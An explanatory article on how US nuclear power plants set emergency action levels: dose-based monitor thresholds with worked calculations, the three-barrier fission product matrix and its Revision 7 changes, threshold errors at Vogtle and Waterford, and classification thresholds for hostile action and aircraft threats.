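Exceeding either the whole-body or the thyroid figure is enough to meet the threshold. The thyroid figures are five times the whole-body figures because the EPA's earlier guidance used that ratio. Both apply at or beyond a location that each plant chooses to separate onsite from offsite doses, usually around the site boundary, so the distance from the vent varies between plants.

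A crew can tell that a release has crossed one of these thresholds from a radiation monitor reaching a value that engineers calculated in advance, from a dose calculation made during the event, or from field measurements.

### Turning a dose into a monitor reading

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

D = Q × X × F × t

D is the dose at the boundary and Q is the release rate in curies per second. X is the atmospheric dispersion factor, which gives the concentration in the air at the boundary for each curie per second released. F is the dose per hour for a given concentration, and t is the exposure time in hours. Engineers know the dose they want to detect, so they solve for the release rate:

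Q = D / (X × F × t)

If a plant's boundary is one kilometer from the vent and its engineers assume an overcast day with a wind of 5 meters per second, the meteorologist Gary Briggs's standard 1973 formulas for open country give a dispersion factor of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ seconds per cubic meter for a release near the ground.

Suppose also that the escaping gas is xenon-135, with one curie of iodine-131 for every hundred curies of xenon. An adult who spends an hour in air containing one curie of xenon per cubic meter would receive about 550 rem. The dose factors in the EPA's Federal Guidance Reports 11 and 12 attribute roughly 160 rem of this to radiation from the xenon and 390 to inhaled iodine. For a General Emergency, leaving the thyroid limit aside for now:

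Q = 1,000 mrem / (2.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 550,000 × 1) ≈ 83 curies of xenon per second

If the vent discharges 50 cubic meters of air per second, this release rate corresponds to about 1.7 curies per cubic meter, or 1.7 microcuries per cubic centimeter. That number is the vent monitor reading in the General Emergency EAL. The readings for Site Area Emergency and Alert are 0.17 and 0.017, because NEI wants plants to use the same weather and mix of isotopes for all three.

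The reading must stay above the threshold for 15 minutes. If the crew detects a release but does not know when it began, the crew assumes 15 minutes have passed. A reading no longer counts once staff have stopped the flow past the monitor. If the calculated threshold is close to or beyond the top of the monitor's range, the Nuclear Energy Institute suggests setting the threshold at 90% to 95% of the monitor's highest accurate reading. Engineers may leave the monitor out if the calculated threshold is more than about 10% above the highest accurate reading.

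The calculation covers one hour of exposure, while the EPA's guide covers four days. A long release can therefore exceed the guide even if the monitor never reaches the General Emergency reading.

### How much the weather matters

Meteorologists sort the atmosphere into stability classes from A, the most turbulent, to F, the calmest. When the wind is light, strong sunshine makes the air turbulent, which dilutes a plume quickly, while on a clear night the plume stays narrow and concentrated. The table repeats the example for both conditions, with a wind of 2 meters per second.

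| Weather | Dispersion factor (s/m³) | Reading that corresponds to 1,000 mrem | Dose in an hour at a reading of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast and windy (class D), as assumed | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 1,000 mrem |
| Calm night (class F) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 15,000 mrem |
| Sunny with light wind (class B) | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 | 400 mrem |

On the calm night, a crew using the precalculated values would declare only an Alert at a reading of 0.15, which is two classes too low, since people at the boundary could receive about 1,400 mrem in an hour. On the sunny afternoon, the crew would declare a General Emergency at a reading of 1.7, when the dose would be less than half the level intended to trigger one.

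The simple formula somewhat overstates the xenon dose at night because it assumes a very wide cloud. But the iodine dose rises in full proportion to the concentration, and at a reading of 0.15 it would reach 1,000 mrem by itself.

Engineers could avoid underestimating doses by assuming calm nighttime weather all year. But a release on a sunny afternoon would then trigger a General Emergency at an actual dose of about 25 mrem, and the county might evacuate people over a dose they receive in about two weeks of ordinary life.

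This is why NEI wants the crew to replace the precalculated reading with a dose assessment based on actual conditions as soon as they have one. The precalculated reading is for the first minutes, when there may not have been time to run the software.

### Field surveys and leaks that bypass the monitors

A vent monitor can only detect gas that flows past it. If gas escapes through a damaged wall or an open door, the vent reading may stay low while people downwind receive a substantial dose. Staff with portable instruments can find such a leak, so NEI 99-01 has separate thresholds for field surveys. A General Emergency, for example, requires a dose rate above 1,000 milliroentgens per hour (roughly 1,000 mrem per hour) that staff expect to last at least an hour. They take the reading with the detector's window closed to block beta particles, leaving the gamma radiation that penetrates the whole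 body. They can also collect air samples and calculate the thyroid dose from breathing that air for an hour.

Field readings help to show how far the plume has spread. The EPA offers a crude rule for use when no good computer model is available:

D₂ = D₁ × (R₁/R₂)^y

Here D₁ and D₂ are the dose rates at the center of the plume at distances R₁ and R₂. The exponent y is 2 in turbulent air (classes A and B), 1.5 in classes C and D, and 1 in calm air (classes E and F). If a team measures 100 mrem per hour one mile from the plant, the rule gives 4 mrem per hour at five miles on a sunny afternoon and 20 on a calm night. The EPA calls this method risky, particularly if the plume is overhead and has not yet reached the ground.

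Surveys cannot provide the earliest warning because a team has to reach the plume first. Fixed monitors around the site would be faster, but the generic EALs leave them out. Many plants do not have these monitors, and those that do may not maintain them as carefully as plant equipment. A plant can ask the NRC to approve an EAL based on such monitors or on a real-time dose projection system.

### Why these thresholds overlap with others

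A release large enough for a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency probably requires damage to several fission product barriers, and barrier damage has its own thresholds. NEI keeps the dose thresholds anyway, for what it calls "classification diversity". In many of the accidents that plants analyze for their safety reports, a serious accident differs from a minor one in how much radioactive material escapes, not in how many barriers are threatened.

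The dose thresholds also apply in every operating mode, while the barrier thresholds apply only when the reactor is hot. If workers drop used fuel during refueling, the crew can still classify the event by the dose outside the plant.

Overlap between dose thresholds and barrier thresholds is useful only if the two methods can fail independently. Dose thresholds are usually reached later, because radioactive material must already be escaping, but staff can use them without understanding what has happened to the core.

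### Uncertainty about what is escaping

The assumed mix of isotopes can matter as much as the weather. In the worked example, a monitor reading of 1.7 corresponds to 1,000 mrem only if the release contains one curie of iodine for every hundred of xenon. The same reading would correspond to about 290 mrem with no iodine and about 1,700 mrem with twice as much. At Three Mile Island, investigators estimated that the release contained roughly 2.5 million curies of noble gases, such as xenon and krypton, and only about 15 curies of iodine. Using the example's mix would have greatly overestimated the danger from that release.

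Garry (2024), in *NRC Update on Radiation Protection Activities*, explains that monitoring iodine and particles in real time is impractical, so staff have to collect samples and analyze them. Until the results arrive, they can estimate the iodine from the noble gas reading, but the ratio between the two is not well known. In an older study of possible improvements, NRC staff estimated that monitors able to identify isotopes in real time would make realistic advice for the public available nearly two hours sooner.

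Even the noble gas reading needs correcting. Many detectors are calibrated to xenon-133, which emits low-energy gamma rays. Soon after a reactor shuts down, the escaping gas also contains short-lived isotopes that emit much more energetic gamma rays. Some types of detector are 10 to 30 times more sensitive to these, so their uncorrected readings are far too high. The error shrinks over hours and days as the short-lived gases decay, so the correction must change over time. Garry, a health physicist at the NRC, says that manufacturers do not convert their calibrations to a realistic mix and that plant staff must do it themselves. He lists using the xenon-133 factor for the whole mix as a potential violation.

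### Children, the thyroid and the 2017 manual

Children generally receive about twice the thyroid dose of adults in the same air, because iodine concentrates in a smaller gland. Whole-body doses typically differ by no more than 15%, which the EPA considers small enough for one evacuation guide to cover everyone. Some states still base protective actions on the child thyroid dose. NEI tells plants in those states to adjust their thresholds to match, which in a simple case would halve the monitor reading used as the threshold.

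In 2017 the EPA dropped its separate thyroid guide for evacuation, which had been 5 to 25 rem for an adult. It argued that the whole-body guide of 1 to 5 rem already covers that range. It kept a guide for potassium iodide tablets, which partly block the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Under that guide, officials should consider the tablets when the projected dose to a child's thyroid reaches 5 rem, with a one-year-old as the reference child.

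The manual is guidance, and plants may keep programs based on the 1992 edition. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)* (2017) advises a plant to consider removing its thyroid thresholds if the state adopts the new manual. The agency classes the removal as a "difference" from the generic guide that does not make the emergency plan less effective.

Dropping the thyroid limit could delay a declaration, though, if the release is rich in iodine. At the General Emergency reading of 1.7 in the worked example, an adult's thyroid would receive about 23 rem in an hour, which is within the EPA's old range but nearly five times the 5 rem threshold in NEI 99-01. With the thyroid limit, the crew would declare at a reading of about 0.35. The argument for dropping the limit is that a simpler scheme is easier to use and that plant and state should work from the same figures.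 The NRC also recommends that plants compare their dose models with the state's before an accident, because the new manual uses newer dose factors and a discrepancy could delay protective actions.

### Wrong numbers at Vogtle

The Vogtle plant in Georgia had badly wrong thresholds twice within a decade. The first time, a spreadsheet converted sieverts per second to millirem per hour incorrectly, and the reviewers missed it. According to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2014), this made the monitor thresholds for the top two classes sixty times too high. Multiplying by 60 instead of 3,600 to convert from seconds to hours would produce an error of that size.

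Under the plant's assumptions, the monitor would not have indicated a Site Area Emergency until the projected dose reached 6,000 mrem, six times the dose that warrants a General Emergency, and it would not have indicated a General Emergency until 60,000 mrem. Vogtle submitted these thresholds to the NRC in 2005 as part of a new scheme, which the agency approved. They were in force from March 2008 to May 2013. The plant's owner, Southern Nuclear, found the mistake while checking for problems similar to one at another of its plants. The NRC issued a White finding, the second-lowest of its four grades. It judged that the scheme was degraded but still working, because staff could have used dose assessments or field measurements, though these might have delayed a declaration.

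In October 2014 Vogtle introduced another error by transposing the thresholds for two monitors, one on the plant vent and one on a steam system exhaust. The resulting values were off by a factor of 42. The company argued that its other ways of recognizing an emergency would still have led to a timely and accurate declaration. The NRC disagreed in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2017), because in a fast-moving release the extra staff who run dose assessments would probably not have arrived within 15 minutes, and the plant had no rapid dose program for the crew to use in the meantime. The agency was also concerned that overly low thresholds could have prompted unnecessary advice to the public. It issued a second White finding.

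The error lasted two years, until NRC staff spotted it while reviewing a license amendment request. *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2017), the NRC's follow-up inspection report from that October, records eight earlier opportunities to catch it. In one case, an outside contractor had identified the mistake, but the emergency planning staff did not recognize its importance or act on it.

### When the dose assessment is wrong too

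A live dose assessment can correct for bad assumptions about the weather, but it may still rely on the same monitors. In January 2022, staff at Waterford 3 Steam Electric Station in Louisiana found incorrect conversion factors in three gas monitors, including the one on the main stack. The NRC (2022) issued a White finding because the calibration error could have made some offsite dose projections less accurate. In a later inspection, the NRC listed a monitor in the fuel handling building among those whose problems affected both emergency classification and dose assessment. An error in such a monitor could lead a crew to classify an emergency incorrectly and then produce a dose assessment that seems to confirm the classification.

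Revision 7 of NEI 99-01 has a new section telling plants to verify the calibration and maintenance of instruments that support dose projections. In an earlier review of such monitors, the NRC found a broad range of faults in design changes, calibration, sampling and maintenance, though none had led to a significant dose to workers or the public.

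## How damage to the three barriers sets the emergency class

A plant usually meets the thresholds in category F of NEI 99-01 before the dose thresholds, because category F depends on the condition of three barriers, which are the fuel cladding, the coolant system and the containment. The crew decides whether each barrier is intact, potentially lost or lost, and a fixed rule determines the emergency class from those three decisions.

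### The 27 combinations

While the reactor is hot, a loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system is an Alert. A loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency. A loss of any two barriers and a loss or potential loss of the third is a General Emergency.

Three barriers, each with three possible states, make 27 combinations. The cladding and the coolant system are interchangeable under these rules, so a short table covers all 27.

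| Cladding and coolant system | Containment intact | Containment potentially lost | Containment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | No class | No class | No class |
| One potentially lost, the other intact | Alert | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| One lost, the other intact | Alert | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| Both potentially lost | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
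| One lost, the other potentially lost | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency |
| Both lost | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency | General Emergency |

Each cell in a row with "one" and "the other" stands for two combinations. Counted that way, 3 combinations give no class, 4 give an Alert, 16 a Site Area Emergency and 4 a General Emergency.

Damage to the containment affects the emergency class less than damage to the other two barriers. If only the containment leaks, there is little radioactive material inside it that could escape, so the matrix assigns no emergency class. Damage to the cladding releases radioactive material into the coolant, and a leak in the coolant system drains the water that protects the fuel. Either is an Alert even if the containment is intact, and a containment fault then raises the class.

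A Site Area Emergency can mean that two barriers are threatened but still working, or that the fuel has burst and a pipe has broken, leaving only the containment. In the second case, the Nuclear Energy Institute advises crews to check the containment frequently, because meeting one more threshold would raise the class to General Emergency. A potential loss of all three barriers is still a Site Area Emergency unless the emergency director judges that two of them have actually failed.

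### Why a sound containment is not enough

At Three Mile Island, the containment held while about half the core melted. The matrix would still put such a plant in a General Emergency, because some thresholds for a potential loss of containment depend on the state of the core.

One sign of a threat to the containment is a radiation reading that corresponds to failure of 20% of the cladding. The figure comes from an NRC manual on estimating releases, which found that a release large enough to require protecting the public would take roughly that much damage. By then the plant must already have lost the two inner barriers, and the Nuclear Energy Institute considers it prudent to treat the containment as threatened too.

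Another threshold for pressurized water reactors applies when the core becomes hot enough for the crew to begin a special procedure to restore cooling. If temperatures are not falling and the water level is not rising after 15 minutes, the containment counts as potentially lost. The delay is based on severe accident studies, which found that such procedures often stop the damage and that the containment then very rarely fails. If the crew can see sooner that the procedure will not work, it should raise the class without waiting.

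### Thresholds for pressurized water reactors

Each plant sets its own values. These examples from Revision 6 are typical.

| Barrier | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | Temperature at the core exit above 700°F, or water down to about the top of the fuel | Temperature at the core exit above 1,200°F, or more than 300 microcuries of iodine per gram of coolant |
| Coolant system | A leak that requires a standby make-up pump, or cooling so rapid that it could crack the vessel | A leak that requires the emergency core cooling system |
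| Containment | Pressure above the design value, enough hydrogen to burn, or severe core damage as described above | An open path to the outside when the building should be sealed, or coolant leaking outside it |

At a pressurized water reactor's normal pressure, water boils at about 650°F. A reading of 700°F means the steam leaving the core is hotter than boiling water, so the tops of the fuel rods are probably dry and damage to the cladding may be starting.

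Exceeding the iodine threshold indicates that the cladding is already damaged. A few fuel rods usually have tiny defects, and a typical license limit for iodine in the coolant is about 1 microcurie per gram. The concentration can spike temporarily when the reactor changes power, but it should stay below the threshold of 300 microcuries per gram. That level corresponds to damage to roughly 2% to 5% of the cladding, or 1,000 to 2,500 rods in a large reactor with 50,000. Staff may need several hours to collect and analyze coolant this radioactive, so a threshold based on a sample is only a backup.

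A radiation monitor inside the containment is much faster. Engineers calculate its thresholds by assuming that all the coolant disperses into the building's air at once. Under Revision 6, the same monitor has three values:

- If the coolant contains only as much radioactive material as the license allows, the reading indicates a loss of the coolant system, which is an Alert.
- At 300 microcuries per gram, the reading indicates that the cladding has failed as well, which is a Site Area Emergency.
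- At 20% cladding failure, the containment is potentially lost too, and the plant is in a General Emergency.

One instrument can thus take a plant through three classes, so its readings need to be accurate. Sprays can wash radioactive material out of the air, and some of it sticks to walls, so the monitor may understate the damage. Radiation from nearby pipes can make it overstate the damage. NEI had planned to replace the two higher values with a core damage assessment and an offsite dose of 750 mrem. According to Young, NEI agreed to restore the values at the NRC's request and added a warning about these errors. Keeping them was probably right for the first minutes of an accident, since a crew can read a monitor immediately but needs time for an assessment.

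### When one problem counts against two barriers

Pressurized water reactors pass their heat to the steam generators through thousands of thin tubes. If a tube ruptures, coolant flows into steam pipes that lead out of the containment. The rupture is an Alert if the steam side is otherwise sound. If that steam generator is also venting uncontrollably to the outside, radioactive coolant can bypass the containment, and the event is a Site Area Emergency.

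Losing the ability to remove heat through the steam generators also counts as a potential loss of both inner barriers, because the fuel may overheat and rising pressure may force coolant out of the system. The plant therefore goes straight to a Site Area Emergency.

NEI tried to remove the cladding half of this rule from Revision 7, which would have made the event an Alert. The dispute was over how much credit a plant should get for a backup cooling method before anyone knows whether it has worked. Young argued that operators can still cool the core by injecting water and releasing steam through relief valves, a method called feed and bleed. He worried that a Site Area Emergency might lead some counties to take precautions that carried their own risks. NRC staff asked for a clearer justification, and the final guide kept the rule.

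### Thresholds for boiling water reactors

A boiling water reactor makes steam inside the vessel, and the water level there is the main evidence that the core has enough cooling. If the crew cannot restore the level and keep it above the top of the fuel, the coolant system counts as lost and the cladding as potentially lost, so one condition is again enough for a Site Area Emergency.

The wording gives operators some time, because the water level may drop below the fuel briefly while they reduce the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can inject water. The plant meets the threshold as soon as it becomes apparent that operators cannot recover the level. This avoids premature declarations, but operators must predict whether the pumps can recover the level as well as read a gauge.

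Some deliberate actions also count as losses. In an emergency, operators may hold relief valves open to reduce the vessel's pressure. The steam goes into a pool inside the containment, but the coolant system counts as lost because it can no longer hold in radioactive material as well as before. The containment also counts as lost if operators vent it during an accident, even to keep it from bursting.

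Two of the containment thresholds have no numerical limit. A pipe break should raise the pressure in the containment building. If the pressure never rises, or rises and then falls rapidly without a planned cause, the containment has probably failed. The crew has to recognize that the pressure is abnormal, which takes more understanding of the accident than most thresholds require.

### When the crew cannot determine the reading

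The water-level threshold for boiling water reactors ends with the words "or cannot be determined". A crew that cannot determine the level must therefore declare the same Site Area Emergency as one that knows the water is below the fuel and cannot raise it. The Nuclear Energy Institute reasons that not being able to tell whether the core has enough cooling is itself a serious challenge to the cladding.

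Under Revision 6, an unknown water level could lead to a General Emergency. The unknown level counted as a loss of the coolant system. If operators also believed that poor cooling was damaging the core, their procedures required them to flood the containment, and that requirement counted as a loss of the cladding and a potential loss of the containment.

This rule removes a reason to wait for better data, which matters because the accidents that disable instruments are often those where waiting is most dangerous. It can also cause a false alarm if the gauges fail while the core is well covered. To limit that risk, the emergency procedures specify when operators should conclude that the water level is unknown.

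The table for pressurized water reactors has no equivalent rule for water level. For both types of reactor, though, the emergency director should consider treating a barrier as potentially lost if nobody can monitor it. This is weaker than the water-level rule, because the director may still decide that the barrier is fine.

A cold reactor gets more leeway because it heats up more slowly. Losing all temperature and water-level readings for 15 minutes during cold shutdown is only an Unusual Event.

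### What Revision 7 changed

Revision 7 keeps the rules of the matrix but changes many of the thresholds. For pressurized water reactors, it sets a stricter test for counting the coolant system as lost. A leak that requires a standby make-up pump no longer counts. A leak that requires emergency core cooling is now a potential loss instead of a loss. The coolant system is lost when the coolant reaches its boiling point.

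NEI also added a second way to recognize that the cladding in these reactors has failed, without relying on the temperature sensors above the core. Operators can use a low water level that lasts for a set time while no water is being injected. A separate measurement might have persuaded the staff at Three Mile Island who dismissed the core temperatures, though that reactor had no gauge for the water level in its vessel.

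The corresponding potential loss now requires 15 minutes of low water level without injection, whereas Revision 6 required only the low level. The change suits plants whose gauges do not cover the full height of the core, but it can delay a declaration if the temperature sensors are out of service.

Damage to 2% of the cladding replaces 300 microcuries per gram as the standard basis for a cladding loss. This should make the calculation more uniform, because most plants' tools for assessing core damage work in percentages. Plants may still use the old figure.

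For boiling water reactors, Revision 7 no longer uses the instruction to flood the containment. The cladding now counts as lost when operators enter their severe accident guidelines, and the containment counts as potentially lost when the crew cannot determine that the vessel will hold the melted core. NEI made these changes to match newer emergency procedures. The changes also separate two steps that used to happen together, so a General Emergency may come later than before. The new containment threshold is still cautious, because uncertainty about whether the vessel will hold counts as a potential loss.

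Revision 7 also narrows a threshold involving containment sprays and similar cooling equipment. Under Revision 6, high pressure with too little of this equipment running for 15 minutes was a potential loss of containment at any pressurized water reactor. Revision 7 applies the threshold only to plants that use large beds of ice to condense steam. Their containments typically have a design pressure of 12 to 15 pounds per square inch, compared with 45 or more for large dry buildings, so they depend much more on this equipment.

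### A pipe break, minute by minute

Suppose a pressurized water reactor is running at full power when a pipe cracks inside the containment. The times below are invented and show when the plant meets each threshold. The crew would then have up to 15 minutes to declare the emergency class.

| Time | Event | Revision 6 | Revision 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The pipe cracks | No class | No class |
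| 10:05 | The crew needs a standby make-up pump | Alert: coolant system potentially lost | No class |
| 10:12 | The crack widens and emergency core cooling starts | Alert: coolant system lost | Alert: coolant system potentially lost |
| 10:16 | The coolant reaches its boiling point | Alert | Alert: coolant system lost |
| 10:40 | The emergency pumps fail | Alert | Alert |
| 10:50 | Water falls to the top of the fuel | Site Area Emergency: cladding potentially lost | Alert |
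| 10:55 | The core exit passes 700°F | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency: cladding potentially lost |
| 11:10 | The core exit passes 1,200°F and the crew starts the restoration procedure | Site Area Emergency: cladding lost | Site Area Emergency: cladding lost |
| 11:25 | The temperature is still rising | General Emergency: containment potentially lost | General Emergency: containment potentially lost |

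The containment has not leaked by 11:25, and a survey team outside the fence would find nothing unusual, so the counties can begin protecting people before a release. If the crew had restarted a pump at 11:15 and temperatures had begun to fall, the plant could have stayed in a Site Area Emergency. The General Emergency might also have come earlier if the radiation monitor had reached its 20% value before 11:25.

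Now suppose the valves that should seal the containment stick open at 10:12, leaving a path to the outside. The plant immediately enters a Site Area Emergency. It reaches a General Emergency when the cladding becomes the third threatened barrier, at 10:50 under Revision 6 or 10:55 under Revision 7. That is at least half an hour earlier than with a sound containment.

### Aids for the control room

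The Nuclear Energy Institute requires each plant's scheme to include an aid, such as a flow chart, a checklist or a scoring system, so that nobody has to work through 27 combinations from memory during an accident. NRC staff may ask a plant to change its format so that plants are more consistent.

Many plants with Westinghouse reactors already use color-coded decision trees in their emergency procedures. A "red" result for core cooling, for instance, can serve as the threshold for a cladding loss, so the crew doesn't have to assess the same readings twice. *Fission product barrier emergency event classification and response system*, a patent that followed the Three Mile Island accident, describes a computer that checks an event's symptoms against a three-barrier matrix.

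A scoring system can be very simple. The following points, for example, reproduce the whole matrix:

| Barrier | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | 4 | 5 |
| Coolant system | 4 | 5 |
| Containment | 2 | 3 |

A total of 4 or 5 is an Alert, 6 to 11 a Site Area Emergency, and 12 or 13 a General Emergency. In the pipe-break example, the plant has 10 points at 11:10 and 12 at 11:25.

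Different combinations of barrier damage can give the same total. A score of 8 could mean that both inner barriers are potentially lost, or that the plant has lost the coolant system and the containment while the cladding is intact. In the second case, a potential loss of the cladding would be enough for a General Emergency. In the first, at least two barriers would have to get worse. The crew therefore needs to see each barrier's state as well as the score.

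## Thresholds for armed attack and other hostile action

The barrier matrix depends on equipment that has failed or a core that has begun to overheat. In an attack, the first evidence is more likely to be a guard's radio call, a telephoned threat or news of a hijacked aircraft, while every gauge in the control room may still read normally. Attackers can also disable, within minutes, several systems that would rarely fail together by accident. A crew that waited for its instruments to show a problem could lose the time it needed to bring in help.

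The 1980 appendix listed some security events. An attempted entry was an example of an Unusual Event, an "ongoing security compromise" was an Alert, and the two highest classes covered imminent and actual loss of physical control of the plant, respectively. To apply these examples, a shift manager had to judge how well the guards were doing without an instrument reading to rely on.

### The 1993 intrusion at Three Mile Island

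At 6:53 a.m. on February 7, 1993, a man who had recently left hospital treatment for mental health problems drove his mother's station wagon into the Three Mile Island plant. He crashed through the fence around the protected area, the zone under armed guard and continuous access control, and then through a roll-up door into the turbine building. Lochbaum recounts in *Three Mile Island Intruder* (2018) that workers locked the control room doors and declared a Site Area Emergency. It took more than four hours to find the man, who was hiding in the turbine building.

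According to the NRC, Unit 1 stayed at full power throughout. A threshold on temperature, pressure or radiation would not have led the crew to declare an emergency. The declaration was still sensible, because for four hours nobody could rule out a bomb in the car or an accomplice.

The investigation raised concerns about how the plant, the NRC and other organizations had responded. Less than three weeks after the intrusion, a bomb in a rented van exploded under the World Trade Center. The NRC later required plants to install vehicle barriers, according to its *Issue 177 Vehicle Intrusion at TMI*. The emergency thresholds did not get a comparable overhaul until after September 11, 2001.

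### From the 2002 orders to the 2011 rule

On February 25, 2002, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their security and make sure that their emergency staffing, facilities and procedures were adequate for a terrorist attack. The order classified a credible threat against a particular site as an Unusual Event.

The agency then reviewed its assumptions about emergencies and decided they still held. It judged that an attack would not cause a larger or faster release than the accidents plants already planned for. But an attack could leave the plant in a very different condition from the ones crews usually practiced. In October 2004 the NRC sent plants advice on communications, resources and procedures, including lessons from "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking team tests the guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* dates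 the regular program of these exercises to the same year, with each plant holding one at least every three years.

The NRC introduced new thresholds in Bulletin 2005-02, dated July 18, 2005, and gave two reasons for declaring emergencies earlier in an attack than in an accident (NRC, 2005). Federal agencies had become better at sharing and assessing intelligence, so a plant might get a warning. Attackers also intend to do damage, so a plant could rely less on the fact that several safety systems rarely fail at once.

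The industry's 1992 guide classified a hostile force inside the protected area as an Alert. The bulletin raised this to a Site Area Emergency and added an Alert for an attack on the company's land outside that area. Plants did not have to adopt the changes, but they had thirty days to tell the NRC what they had done or planned to do. A plant that copied the bulletin's wording would probably not need approval first.

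The industry wrote its own guidance in parallel, a May 2005 white paper that it revised that November. The NRC proposed to endorse it in *Proposed Generic Communication; Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance* (2006) and did so on July 19, 2006, in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-12. The Nuclear Energy Institute then added the thresholds to the main industry guide in Revision 5, *Methodology for Development of Emergency Action Levels* (2008).

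Much of this was only advice before November 2011, when the NRC issued a rule that added a definition of hostile action to its emergency planning regulations. The rule also required every plant to cover hostile action in its EALs and to simulate an attack in at least one exercise in each eight-year cycle.

### The ladder

NEI 99-01 defines hostile action as an act toward a plant or its staff that uses violent force to destroy equipment, take hostages or intimidate the company to achieve an end. The definition includes attacks by air, land or water. It excludes civil disobedience and crimes that are not part of a concerted attack on the plant, so a hunter's stray shot or a fight between employees does not count.

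These are the thresholds in Revision 6:

| Class | Code | Threshold (any one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | HU1 | A security condition without hostile action; a credible threat against the site; or a validated NRC warning of an aircraft threat |
| Alert | HA1 | Hostile action in the owner-controlled area; or a validated NRC warning of an attacking aircraft within 30 minutes of the site |
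| Site Area Emergency | HS1 | Hostile action in the protected area |
| General Emergency | HG1 | Hostile action in the protected area, and either staff cannot control the nuclear reaction, core cooling or heat removal, or used fuel is damaged or soon will be |

The owner-controlled area is usually all the land the company controls around the plant. If that land is very large, the plant may set the boundary closer to the protected area.

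In Revision 5, losing the control room did not meet the threshold for a General Emergency if staff could still run the safety equipment from another location.

### Location in place of damage

To declare an Alert or a Site Area Emergency, the crew needs to know only where the attackers are. A guard can report almost at once which fence they have crossed, but finding out what they have damaged might take hours and lead to deaths. The Nuclear Energy Institute treats movement from the outer area into the protected area as a greater threat to the plant, whether or not anything has failed.

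This is a rough measure. Attackers pinned down just inside the fence put the plant in a Site Area Emergency even if they cannot reach any safety equipment. An employee who quietly disables a pump may be more dangerous, but the definition of hostile action emphasizes violent force. The crew might therefore classify the sabotage as a security condition, which is an Unusual Event, until it meets a threshold in another category.

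The guide does adjust for what is at each location. Many plants keep older used fuel in dry storage, sometimes in a separate fenced area. The guide classifies an attack there as only an Alert, even inside that fence. The Nuclear Energy Institute cites an NRC analysis that found the worst accident at such a facility would give a member of the public a dose of no more than 1 rem.

The security thresholds also change what an emergency class means to county officials. The NRC explained that these thresholds did not rest solely on the chance of a radioactive release, because a plant under attack needs help quickly and nobody can predict the damage. A Site Area Emergency may therefore mean that two barriers are failing or that armed men are inside the fence of an undamaged plant. County officials need to know which, because an attack requires police first.

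### Aircraft

A plant cannot track a hijacked airliner, so it relies on a warning from outside. The military's air defense command, NORAD, can supply the aircraft's size and status to the NRC's operations center, which calls the plant. Staff then validate the message. Under Revision 5, they did this by calling the NRC back or by another approved method.

An airliner flying at 500 miles per hour covers 250 miles in half an hour, and in much of the eastern United States many plants are within that distance. Revision 5 limited the disruption by requiring a declaration only from the plant that was specifically threatened. This works if somebody knows the target, which may not happen until late in the flight.

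The crew usually has 15 minutes to declare an emergency, but an aircraft ten minutes away could arrive sooner. Staff therefore need to start protecting themselves as soon as they have validated the warning.

In Revision 5, the aircraft threshold for an Alert applied only to an "airliner", meaning a plane large enough to do significant damage. Revision 6 replaced "airliner" with "aircraft".

If a plane hits the site without warning, the plant crew may not know whether it was an accident. The FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration, NORAD or the NRC would be expected to clarify this, but under the guide, the emergency director should not unduly delay the declaration while waiting for them.

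### Whose report counts

A ground attack meets the threshold when the supervisor of the on-duty guards reports it. The Nuclear Energy Institute chose the supervisor because that person is trained to confirm a security event. Control room operators have few ways to check a report of gunfire at the fence, so the guide calls timely and accurate communication between them and the guards essential.

The supervisor also has to judge intent, which no instrument measures. The 1993 intruder was not part of a concerted attack, so in hindsight his intrusion might not meet the present definition of hostile action. It could then be a security condition and only an Unusual Event. But at 6:53 a.m., a car coming through the fence would have looked much the same whoever was driving, so treating it as hostile until proven otherwise seems safer.

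Anyone with a telephone can fake a threat, but it would be hard to fake a plant condition such as a falling water level on several independent gauges. To deal with hoaxes, the guide requires staff to assess a threat's credibility under a site procedure, and it classifies even a credible threat as only an Unusual Event. This keeps the disruption from a false alarm fairly limited, but it also means that a real warning gets only a modest response unless it involves an approaching aircraft.

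### Secrecy and notification

Emergency plans are public, and a detailed list of security thresholds could help an attacker. Under the guide, plants should therefore keep sensitive details in the security plan, and an EAL may refer to them by number, as in "Security event #2, #5 or #9". This means outsiders cannot check whether those events are in the right class the way they can with a published temperature or leak rate.

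A plant must warn the NRC quickly, even if details of the event are secret. In 2005 the rules gave a plant up to an hour to report a security event. The NRC asked plants to call within about 15 minutes, in case terrorists planned to strike several plants at once and it needed to warn the others. It asked plants to make this change within 60 days, sooner than it could have written a new rule. A regulation that took effect in 2023 made it mandatory to report hostile action within 15 minutes.

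### Protecting staff during an attack

In an Alert, staff normally assemble, supervisors account for everyone, and the emergency organization opens its on-site centers. During an armed attack, these steps could gather people in the open or send them past the attackers. If an airliner is approaching, spreading people out may be safer.

The 2005 bulletin asked plants to consider other actions, and the later guides list evacuation, dispersal and sheltering as options. The choice depends on the attack. People may be safer behind locked doors if gunmen are outside, but they need to leave a building that an aircraft may hit.

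Keeping everyone away during an attack could leave the plant without engineers and repair crews it may need to prevent a release. Some plants had decided not to call in parts of their emergency organization until guards had secured the site. If an attack came outside working hours, the NRC thought it prudent to call in the whole emergency organization and have them gather at an alternative facility nearby. During working hours, it thought plants should consider moving emergency staff from the site to that facility. The staff would then be ready to enter when the attack ended, but the operators on shift would have to manage without them until then.

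### Why Revision 7 dropped the top threshold

Revision 7 leaves the triggers for the three lower classes unchanged but deletes HG1, the General Emergency for hostile action. The deletion followed the first round of hostile-action exercises, in which overlapping thresholds confused decision-makers.

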